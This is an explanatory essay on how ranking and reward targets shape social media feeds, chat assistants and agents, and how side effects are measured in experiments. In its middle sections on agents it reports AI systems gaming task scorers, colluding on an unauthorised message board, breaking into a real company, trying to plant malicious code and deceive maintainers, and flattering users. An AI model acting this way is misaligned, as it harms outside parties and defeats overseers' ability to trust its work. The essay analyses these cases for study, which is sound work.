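The 19 weights can conflict, and the combined ranking might match nobody's wishes, so the researchers tested whether people could recognise their own settings. They re-ranked participants' real X feeds, showed each person the original and re-ranked versions without labels, and asked which one followed their values. One experiment, with 141 people, took the weights from a questionnaire. Another, with 250, gave people controls and let them watch the feed change. People could tell the two versions apart. This was harder when they had adjusted more values, but the difficulty eventually levelled off.

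The order of posts in the new feeds had almost no relation to their order in the old ones. Across 188 new feeds, the average Kendall's τ was 0.06. This statistic is the share of pairs of posts that both feeds put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.06 means 53% of pairs kept their order, compared with 50% by chance.

People may recognise a feed without being better off with it, and these experiments didn't follow them through months of use. Few people may bother to set the controls. The labels are also uncertain, because readers can see different values in the same post. The approach does allow for differences between users that a single rule would miss. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite earlier work in which some users wanted to avoid all unreliable content, while others wanted to see it so that they could talk to friends and relatives who believed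 it.

Epstein worries about "value echo chambers", in which people see only posts that reflect their values. He suspects that many people, if asked to think about it, would want some variety, but says he has no data on this. Milli and colleagues' results make the worry plausible, at least for politics. A platform or government could also set the weights itself and impose its values on everyone, a risk that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge.

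### Do feeds change people's politics?

The audits show that engagement ranking selects angrier posts, but people might read these and forget them. Experiments that change people's feeds can test this. Many of them measure *affective polarisation*, roughly how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other, with warmth rated from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

The largest early experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, with Meta's cooperation. In separate studies, researchers gave people a chronological feed, reduced their exposure to reshared posts, moved like-minded sources down the feed or removed political adverts. They detected no effect from any of these changes on polarisation or the other political attitudes they measured. People given the chronological feed saw different political content and used the platforms less.

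These results count against the strongest claims about algorithms and polarisation, but *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to interpret them cautiously. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

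Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, which was also the result at Meta. Switching it on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch affected polarisation or party loyalty.

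The asymmetry probably arose because the algorithm changed whom people followed. Among those who switched it on, 11.7% followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. People tended to keep following such accounts when the algorithm was switched off, so a later experiment with a chronological feed would miss part of the algorithm's effect. The people who had already chosen a chronological feed may also have been easier to influence than the majority who kept the default, which would explain some of the asymmetry without any lasting effect.

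Instead of switching off the whole algorithm, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and flagged any with at least four. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the ten-day experiment, with the feed altered for the last seven days. Those who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate these effects with at least three years of the recent rise in American polarisation.

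In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer and larger test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. Two promoted *bridging* posts, which show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Another two replaced political posts, one with posts that broke party stereotypes and the other with posts likely to interest both parties. The fifth added news from credible sources.

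| Experiment | Change to the feed | Affective polarisation | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Algorithm off | No detectable change | Fell |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | Algorithm on | No detectable change | Rose |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | Algorithm off | No detectable change | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer | No significant change |
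| Stray and colleagues, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings, taken together | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit, rose slightly on X |

The pattern suggests that the kind of post matters more than whether an algorithm orders the feed. A chronological feed can still be full of hostile posts if a person follows hostile accounts. The effects are small, though. In the six-month study, the overall polarisation index fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, and there was no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

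It is less clear that a platform could make such changes without losing business. Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on engagement and thought any real effect would be small. But people whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower reposted 0.46% of what they saw, against 0.74% in the control group. That 38% difference could be due to chance in a sample of 727, but a platform would want to know before changing everyone's feed. The larger study is more reassuring, because daily use changed by less than half a minute on each platform and went up on X.

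Stray and colleagues also found that people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms with the alternative rankings. Lower polarisation may be good for a country without making X more pleasant to use, so a platform that ranked only by its users' satisfaction might reject a change that helped everyone else.

All these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users, while everyone else went on posting as before. If a whole platform stopped rewarding angry replies, politicians and publishers would have less reason to provoke them. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their extension did. Facebook's 2018 change reached everyone, and the Polish party's response suggests that the people who write posts can adjust to a new ranking, with good or bad results.

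## Approval and task success as targets for chat assistants and agents

Developers of chat assistants can ask users directly whether they approve of an answer, by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under it. This removes a source of error found in feeds, where the system has to infer from a reply whether the user was pleased or angry. But people also approve of answers that are wrong or bad for them, and an assistant trained on approval can learn to give such answers. For *agents*, systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser, developers often rely on an automatic check of whether the task is complete. Flattery doesn't help an agent pass such a check, but the check usually doesn't cover how the agent got its result.

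### What each signal rewards

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. This *pre-training* gives it knowledge and fluency but doesn't make it a good assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then trains the model on good answers written by people or by existing models. Next, it has the model write answers to requests, rates them using several *reward signals*, and adjusts the model so that highly rated answers become more likely. The weights on these signals affect which answers the model learns to give, as the weights on likes and replies affect which posts X's feed shows.

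The table lists the main signals that developers use, along with the comparison tests that decide which version they release.

| Signal | What it rewards | What it can omit |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by people paid to compare answers | Answers that look good to a rater | Errors the rater can't spot, and later effects |
| Ratings by another model | Answers that fit its guidelines as it applies them | Whatever the guidelines don't cover |
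| Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Answers that please the person who asked | Users who press neither button, and everyone else the answer affects |
| Automatic task scores, such as whether a program passes its tests | Results that pass the check | How the system got the result |
| Comparison tests before release | Versions that users like or use more | Harm that doesn't change ratings or use during the test |

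Developers commonly turn comparisons into a reward by training a second model to give every answer a score, r, so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Suppose raters prefer a flattering answer to a frank one 60% of the time. The flattering answer then scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An assistant that maximises this score will flatter every time, although raters preferred the frank answer 40% of the time. To prevent this, the developer has to add a signal that outweighs the 0.41 or limit how far training can move the model from its earlier behaviour.

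### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*: it agreed with users and flattered them too much. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had put too much emphasis on short-term feedback. It published a longer account a few days later.

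The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, users' past conversations and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while 60% of users would give the frank answer a thumbs-up and 85% the flattering one. The frank answer scores higher if engineers add 0.5 times the thumbs-up share (1.1 to 1.025), or if they instead make a change that halves the primary signal (0.4 to 0.3). But if they make both changes, the flattering answer scores higher (0.725 to 0.7), so engineers who tested each change separately would not see the flattery.

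OpenAI tested the combined model before release. The results of its standard evaluations, which cover personality as well as skills such as mathematics and coding, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone. The release process included no specific test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

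The A/B test was a weak check. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage patterns, and the update had just added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. Any assistant trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test of approval whether or not its answers have improved, so the test was unlikely to reveal a fault in using those ratings for training.

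By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early trial for some users.

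A sycophancy test has to distinguish deference from ignorance, since an assistant that agrees with a false claim may not know better. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* does this by asking each question twice, once plainly and once with the user stating a wrong belief. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong the first way and 32 wrong the second. The difference of 12 measures how much the user's belief changed its answers. According to the paper, training for warmth can increase sycophancy. This is relevant to GPT-4o because OpenAI had been adjusting the model's personality to make it feel more intuitive.

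### Return visits as a measure of usefulness

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) described how the company wanted to judge the product. OpenAI said it cared more about whether people leave having done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. But it also paid attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it took as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It expected people who get real help to subscribe for the long term. The post also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

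Return visits are a better proxy than time spent. An assistant that solves a problem in one minute instead of ten scores lower on time spent but may gain a regular user. However, someone may come back because the last answer was comforting, or because it solved only half the problem. Good advice about a quarrel might end the quarrel and remove the reason to return. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with chatbots, cites research by Moore and colleagues in which chatbots' endorsement of users' delusions tended to accompany continued conversation. This is only a correlation, and people with stronger delusions may both talk longer and draw more endorsement.

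A company that uses return visits to decide which versions of an assistant to release can make the assistant more flattering, even if it never trains a model on those visits. Suppose engineers propose 200 small updates, of which 100 make the assistant slightly more flattering and 100 make it slightly less so. Flattered users return a little more often, so the company releases 55 of the first group but only 45 of the second. The assistant ends up ten steps more flattering, although nobody intended this and each decision looked reasonable.

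Release tests probably push a model towards flattery less than training does. A release test produces one yes-or-no decision on a whole update, whereas training uses ratings of a vast number of individual responses. Usefulness also brings people back, perhaps much more than flattery does. The pressure could still grow if companies test more updates or rely more heavily on return visits. OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes software for such tests, in September 2025. The purchase shows that OpenAI values this testing, but it doesn't show which metric decides a release. OpenAI's August statement doesn't specify how much weight return visits get relative to its other aims. A sycophancy score could serve as a *guardrail metric*, a quantity watched during a test so that a gain in the main metric doesn't hide a harm. An update that brought more people back but raised the score would then fail.

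### Do people prefer answers that serve them worse?

Approval is a good target only if people like the answers that help them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this with advice about personal conflicts. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as lying about when a document was sent.

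The paper's headline result is that the models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". The figure appears to be an average gap in percentage points across three sets of requests, since one of the human baselines is 0% and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero. That baseline reflects how the researchers chose the Reddit posts, though they report that the result held against other baselines, including judgements by paid online workers.

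They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an assistant over eight rounds. The table shows how much the flattering version shifted people's answers on scales from 1 to 7.

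| Experiment | People | How right they felt | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying how human the reply sounded | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to ask the same adviser again. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones. The other person neither rates the answer nor decides whether to keep using the assistant, so a missing apology is an externality that approval scores would not measure.

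These experiments compared flattery with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version because people often read neutral replies as agreement, so some of the difference may come from the critical assistant persuading people that they were wrong. Reddit readers had judged who was right in the imagined conflicts, but this is less clear in the real ones, where some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

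*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattery with a neutral assistant that offered several perspectives without taking a side. In an extra study of 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This gives some reason to attribute part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found to the critical replies in their experiments, although the two teams measured different outcomes.

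Their main experiment lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 people. A control group used no assistant, and the rest discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging one. At the end, the flattering group rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The flattering group didn't spend less time with other people. The researchers link their lower satisfaction to how understood they felt. People in the neutral group felt more understood by others than by the assistant, by 0.56 points, but in the flattering group the difference was 0.13 points. The effect on satisfaction is small, and satisfaction was a secondary measure that the researchers had registered as exploratory.

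The same experiment casts doubt on one remedy OpenAI announced after the GPT-4o episode, which was to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. People with the flattering assistant kept finding it more helpful than the other participants found theirs, and felt better after each conversation. Their sense that it understood them grew over the three weeks. A developer who measured satisfaction with the assistant over that period would probably have chosen the flattering version, because the loss was in people's satisfaction with their friends and family, which the developer would not have measured.

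Another 500 people tried all three assistants without labels and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering assistant, well above the third expected by chance. They mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to value its objective advice. A company that set a single default by majority choice would give everyone the flattering assistant, even though nearly half preferred another.

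Newer models still have this problem. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions and compared the results with its default behaviour. One instruction was to put accuracy before agreement, another was to agree with users even at the expense of accuracy, and a third, which the table leaves out, was to be gently supportive.

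| | Accuracy first | Default | Agreement first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user's stated view in a survey of opinions | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy on factual questions when the user kept pushing a wrong answer | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |

About 400 people then each used one of the four versions, half to discuss policy questions and half to get feedback on emails. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but didn't rate the two flattering versions significantly higher than the default. A developer relying on these ratings would therefore have little warning that accuracy had fallen from 59.6% to 8.7%. Each group had only about 50 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

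The accurate version didn't produce better emails, as graded by another model. It also didn't change people's opinions more often, although it was more likely than the default to reduce their confidence. So Naveed and Fain did not find that the more popular versions served these users worse on either task. The emails were about noisy neighbours and the wrong headphones, subjects on which an agreeable assistant has little chance to mislead anyone. The case that people prefer answers that harm them is stronger for personal conflicts, where a flattering reply affects whether someone apologises.

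### Agents scored on finishing the task

Developers can avoid relying on approval when a computer can check the result. For example, a bookkeeping agent has to make a firm's records match its bank statement, and a program checks that the totals agree. The agent can pass by finding the missing invoice or, more quickly, by deleting the entry that doesn't fit, and it gets the same reward either way.

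The problem is worst when a task has no honest solution, because any pass then rewards cheating. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 tasks are impossible because of setup mistakes. An honest version of the agent solves 60 of the other 80 and scores 60. Another version solves only 55 of those but tricks the checker on 15 of the impossible tasks, and scores 70. A developer who trains on the score, or uses it to choose between versions, will favour the second.

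In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some of the test's problems were impossible, and that about 1,200 agents worked together to find ways to cheat and get them past an automated scoring system. Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined the incident at OpenAI's offices over six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared, unauthorised message board.

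OpenAI agents appear to have broken into a real company mainly to learn how a test would mark their work. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes a passage saying that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, but the score rewarded any answer that the scorer accepted.

The investigators inferred this motive from messages and written reasoning. There was too much to read by hand in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected any. Even if the agents did want a high score, that doesn't show how they came to want one. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine, after such incidents, whether particular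 training runs reinforced the behaviour. Until someone does this, training on task scores is a plausible but unconfirmed cause of the attack.

OpenAI says that a model's tendency to break into systems can fall by a factor of more than 100 when it runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions (Defense One, 2026). If so, a test run without them is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT would behave this way. But users would also need to know the rate before the reduction to work out how large the remaining risk is.

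### Counting unsanctioned actions in 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in its own tests that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

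| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The figures of 21%, 3% and zero aren't reliable failure rates, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left material that later agents found and reused. The zero is also weak evidence because, if the other models took such actions in 5% of runs, 44 independent runs would still show none about one time in ten.

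AISI concludes that the agents acted this way to complete the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to exceed the task's limits to succeed. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did the same with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to target real people, because AISI hadn't thought models with safety training needed that instruction. AISI doesn't know how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test, which makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

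### Scoring side effects apart from success

AISI's count is useful because it doesn't depend on whether the agents solved the challenge. A benchmark for agents can likewise measure side effects separately from task success. Its designer lists the changes that each task requires, records the state of the files, accounts and messages before and after the run, and counts any change not on the list as a side effect. For the bookkeeping agent, the list would include adding a missing invoice but not deleting an entry. Unlike the impact penalties tested in grid worlds, this method can detect harms that don't reduce what the agent can do later.

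Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 70 | 64 |
| Tasks completed with no unlisted change | 55 | 63 |
| Tasks failed, with an unlisted change | 8 | 0 |

Agent A succeeded at more tasks than agent B but completed fewer cleanly. A also made unlisted changes during eight failed runs, which the first two rows don't count. Including those, A made unlisted changes in 23 runs and B in one. A firm that subtracted w points from the task success count for each such run would prefer B if w were above 6/22, or about 0.27. Reporting the counts separately lets each firm choose its own w, and a bank may want a much higher one than a games studio.

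The benchmark should also count failed attempts. If AISI had looked only for damage, it would have recorded nothing for its most serious case, because a person happened to stop the attempt. Someone still has to choose which files, accounts and messages to record, and the benchmark will miss any side effect that leaves no trace in them.

Impossible tasks can be useful in such a benchmark if its designers include them deliberately. An agent should report that it can't finish such a task and can pass only by cheating, so the pass rate measures cheating directly. The designers would have to keep those passes out of the success score and any reward used for training. They would also need to confine the agents, since both incidents in July reached real organisations from inside a test. AISI now plans to check that its tasks are solvable as intended, limit agents' internet access and watch runs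 as they happen.

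## Measuring side effects in a system already in use

A benchmark can compare an agent's files before and after a run because the test environment is small enough to record in full. A feed or a route planner in daily use affects far more people, whose lives also change for many other reasons. To isolate the system's effect, companies use A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the current version or a new one. If each group has n users and the outcome has standard deviation σ, the standard error of the difference between the groups' averages is σ√(2/n), so quadrupling the number of users halves the standard error.

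*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of experts from 15 online platforms. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 tests a year, and some run more than 100,000. A typical test lasts between three days and three months.

Even a very large test can miss effects on people outside the group that receives the new version, effects that appear after the test ends, and effects that nobody records. The delivery firm's two-week test could miss the traffic that its vans push onto other roads, the contract the firm loses a year later, and the noise outside the school.

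### When one person's treatment changes another's outcome

Statisticians call it *interference* when one person's treatment in an experiment affects another person's outcome. Interference can make a harmful change look beneficial, as Pigou's two roads show. At the best split, half the drivers spend half an hour on the narrow road and half spend an hour on the wide one. To test a feature that sends drivers down the narrow road, an app company gives it to 1% of all drivers, chosen at random from those on the wide road. The narrow road then carries 51% of the traffic and takes 0.51 hours. Each driver with the feature saves about 29 minutes compared with the control group, which is still on the wide road. The company launches the feature to everyone, all drivers take the narrow road, and the average trip rises from 0.75 hours to 1 hour.

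The harm had already begun during the test. For every 100 drivers, the one who moved saved 0.49 hours, but the 50 already on the narrow road lost 0.01 hours each, or 0.50 hours in total. The control group's times did not reflect this loss, because the wide road always takes an hour.

Let u(x, X) be a person's outcome, where x is 1 if that person has the new version and 0 otherwise, and X is the share of other people who have it. An ordinary test estimates u(1, X) − u(0, X) while X is small. The company needs to know u(1, 1) − u(0, 0), the difference in a person's outcome between everyone having the new version and nobody having it.

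Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, applies this distinction to teenagers' mental health. In many trials, people quit social media for a few weeks. The benefits look small, which critics cite as evidence against the theory that social media harmed a generation. Felton replies that a teenager who quits alone still has friends who are online, and may now feel left out. These trials also study quitting after years of use, whereas the theory is about joining. A habit of comparing oneself with others might easily outlast a three-week break. Felton's argument weakens this evidence against the theory but doesn't show that the theory is true, and Felton doesn't claim it does.

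### Testing whole towns, or switching on and off

One way to include interference in the measurement is to give the new version to everyone in some towns and to nobody in others. The result then includes any effects that residents of a town have on one another. It still misses effects that cross town borders and changes in the culture of a whole country.

The cost is precision, which now depends mainly on the number of towns. If each town has m users, and a share ρ of the variation in outcomes is between towns, the variance of the estimate is

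1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as large as in a test that assigns the same people individually. With a million users in 100 towns of 10,000, and only 1% of the variation between towns, this factor is about 101. The test is then about as precise as an ordinary one with 9,900 users. Adding users in the same towns hardly helps, because even with unlimited users per town the equivalent can't exceed 10,000.

The other common design, a *switchback*, turns the new version on and off for a whole system. Google's rerouting experiment did this with cities. According to *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020), the precision of a switchback depends on the total number of assignments. A city that switches once a day for four weeks therefore provides 28 observations, even if it records millions of trips.

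Switchbacks also suffer from *carryover*. Drivers who learn a shortcut on Monday may still use it on Tuesday, when the feature is off, so the two days differ less than they should. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) analyses the resulting error for systems in which the influence of past states fades at a geometric rate. Without carryover, the error in an experiment of length T would shrink in proportion to T^(−1/2). With carryover, standard designs achieve only T^(−1/3), so halving the error takes an experiment eight times as long instead of four. Ignoring the data from a "burn-in" period after each switch brings the rate back to nearly T^(−1/2). *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) proposes switching many units in a balanced pattern, which recovers some precision while still allowing for carryover.

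Neither remedy helps with slow effects. If users take months to lose patience with a feature, they will be equally impatient on days when it is on and days when it is off.

### Waiting a year, or predicting what a year would show

The direct way to measure a slow effect is a *holdout*, a small random group that doesn't receive the change for months or years. Someone has to maintain the old version for that group, and its members miss out if the change is an improvement. A holdout of individuals is still open to interference. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms kept some users on a chronological feed for long periods and found that these users spent less time there and were less likely to stay. The platforms measured only the effects on people viewing the feed, not on the people who post or the viewers' friends.

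Most teams can't wait for the long-run outcome, so they use a *surrogate*, an early outcome that predicts it. Let S be the number of days a person is active in the first week, and Y the number of active days in the next six months. From past records, the team estimates h(s), the average of Y among people with S = s. The predicted long-run effect is the average of h(S) in the new-version group minus its average in the control group. If each extra active day in the first week goes with 15 more active days later, and the new version adds an average of 0.2 active days in the first week, the team predicts 3 more active days per person over the next six months.

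This works only if the change affects activity over the following six months (Y) *only through* activity in the first week (S). Once we know how active someone was in the first week, knowing which version they had must not improve our prediction of Y. The link between S and Y must also be causal. People with plenty of free time are active both early and late, so pushing someone into an extra visit this week may not bring 15 more later. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave the example of a team whose past tests show that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. The team can send a notification every seven days, which raises day-7 activity without necessarily raising day-60 activity.

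Facebook's analysts tested sending people only the few notifications they were likely to find most relevant. Visits fell at first, so a team that used early visits as its surrogate would have dropped the idea. The analysts kept the test running for a year. Use gradually recovered, and by the end people who received fewer notifications were using Facebook more than the control group, according to the company's account as quoted in the blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023). Sigerson and colleagues also report an early fall and a later rise, though they describe the measure as time spent. They don't say how large either effect was, so the importance of the reversal is unclear.

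The analysts thought that people opened the app more often of their own accord when they were disturbed less. If so, the change affected later use in a way that early visits did not capture, which violates the surrogate assumption.

Most of the workshop's participants thought reversals between short-term and long-term results were rare, and that publications exaggerate them because they make good stories. At Netflix, launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Known exceptions include games that charge players aggressively and changes to pricing or content quality, where a short-term gain may come at the user's expense.

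| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality rules from a group's feed | More activity after one month, with about 0.4% more posts and other items shown | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time than the holdout group after three months |

Netflix's comparison couldn't have detected a reversal that took two years. Teams also tend to stop tests with very large early effects, so the long tests that exist aren't representative. In nearly all this work, the long-term outcome is one for the platform, such as retention or revenue, and a surrogate could predict retention perfectly without showing whether users sleep worse.

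Platforms can also learn the link between early and late effects from past experiments instead of past users, and the participants generally preferred this method. It requires many long experiments, and chance can create a false link. If the group given the new version happens to contain keener users, both its early and its late figures will be high. A set of experiments on changes that do nothing would therefore appear to show that early gains lead to late ones. Platforms can remove this source of error by randomly splitting each experiment's users into two halves and taking the early result from one half and the late result from the other.

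### What people would pay for everyone to leave

People who don't use a platform rarely appear in its tests, but they may suffer if everyone around them uses it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) put a price on this harm in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. In 2023 they asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks.

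The students made a series of choices that revealed the smallest payment they would accept to leave the platform. A computer then drew an offer at random, and a student who would accept less than the offer could be selected to leave and receive the full amount. Overstating their minimum could not raise the offer, but it could make students miss one they would have been willing to accept.

The researchers repeated the question for three situations. For the third, they told students that one randomly chosen person would decide for all participants at the university, and that everyone else would receive exactly the payment they needed. This was meant to keep students from worrying about what the others would lose.

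| Average among users | TikTok (371 people) | Instagram (235 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Only I leave | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| I leave, and the other participants have been asked to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participants leave, including me | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share who would pay for all participants to leave | 60% | 46% |

In the earlier notation, the first row estimates u(1, X) − u(0, X), where X is now the share of others who use the platform. This is $55 for TikTok. The third row estimates u(1, X) − u(0, 0), which is −$24 for TikTok. Subtracting the first from the third gives u(0, X) − u(0, 0), the effect on a non-user of others using the platform. For TikTok this is −24 − 55 = −$79 over four weeks. Students who did not use TikTok would have paid a similar amount, $65 on average, for the others to leave.

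The usual way of valuing a platform covers only the first row. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) used it with a much larger and more representative sample and found that Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X were each worth between $78 and $101 a month to the average user. This is consistent with the negative figures in the third row, because a person might require $80 to leave a platform while everyone else stays, yet still wish that nobody had joined it.

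The most serious reason to be careful with the third row is that no mass departure took place. The researchers promised one only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and their panel covered about 7% of undergraduates on average. They admit that this came close to deceiving the participants. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of a mass departure at 45%, and those who thought it more likely did not give less negative answers. But the answers are still predictions about a month that nobody in the study experienced.

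The sample also leans towards people who are willing to leave. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Instagram's average of −$6 is close enough to zero that a fuller sample might well have made it positive. Its median was $10, while TikTok's was −$10.

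Bursztyn and colleagues argue that their figures understate the problem, because some people would have stayed on the platform even during a mass departure. They may be right, but closing a platform everywhere would also cut students off from friends and entertainers elsewhere, which a campus-wide break would not. The method doesn't automatically produce negative values. When the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, students needed a substantial payment to accept everyone losing access.

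Asking about collective change can alter other conclusions too. In January 2025, days before a planned American ban on TikTok, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues asked 900 young users what they would need to be paid to give up another app (*Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, 2025). If they alone left TikTok, about as many valued Snapchat less as valued it more. If the ban removed everyone, the share who valued Snapchat more exceeded the share who valued it less by 15 percentage points. An experiment that took only individuals off TikTok would have suggested that Snapchat had little to gain from the ban.

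### Guardrail metrics and the harm they let through

For routine releases, a team can record a few guardrail metrics alongside its objective. The best ones measure things the new version might make worse to get a better score. For the delivery planner, these include the number of parcels left for the next day and the number of vans passing a school. A guardrail has to respond before the test ends and shouldn't simply rise and fall with the objective. Time spent is a poor guardrail for clicks, because a feed that provokes people may raise both.

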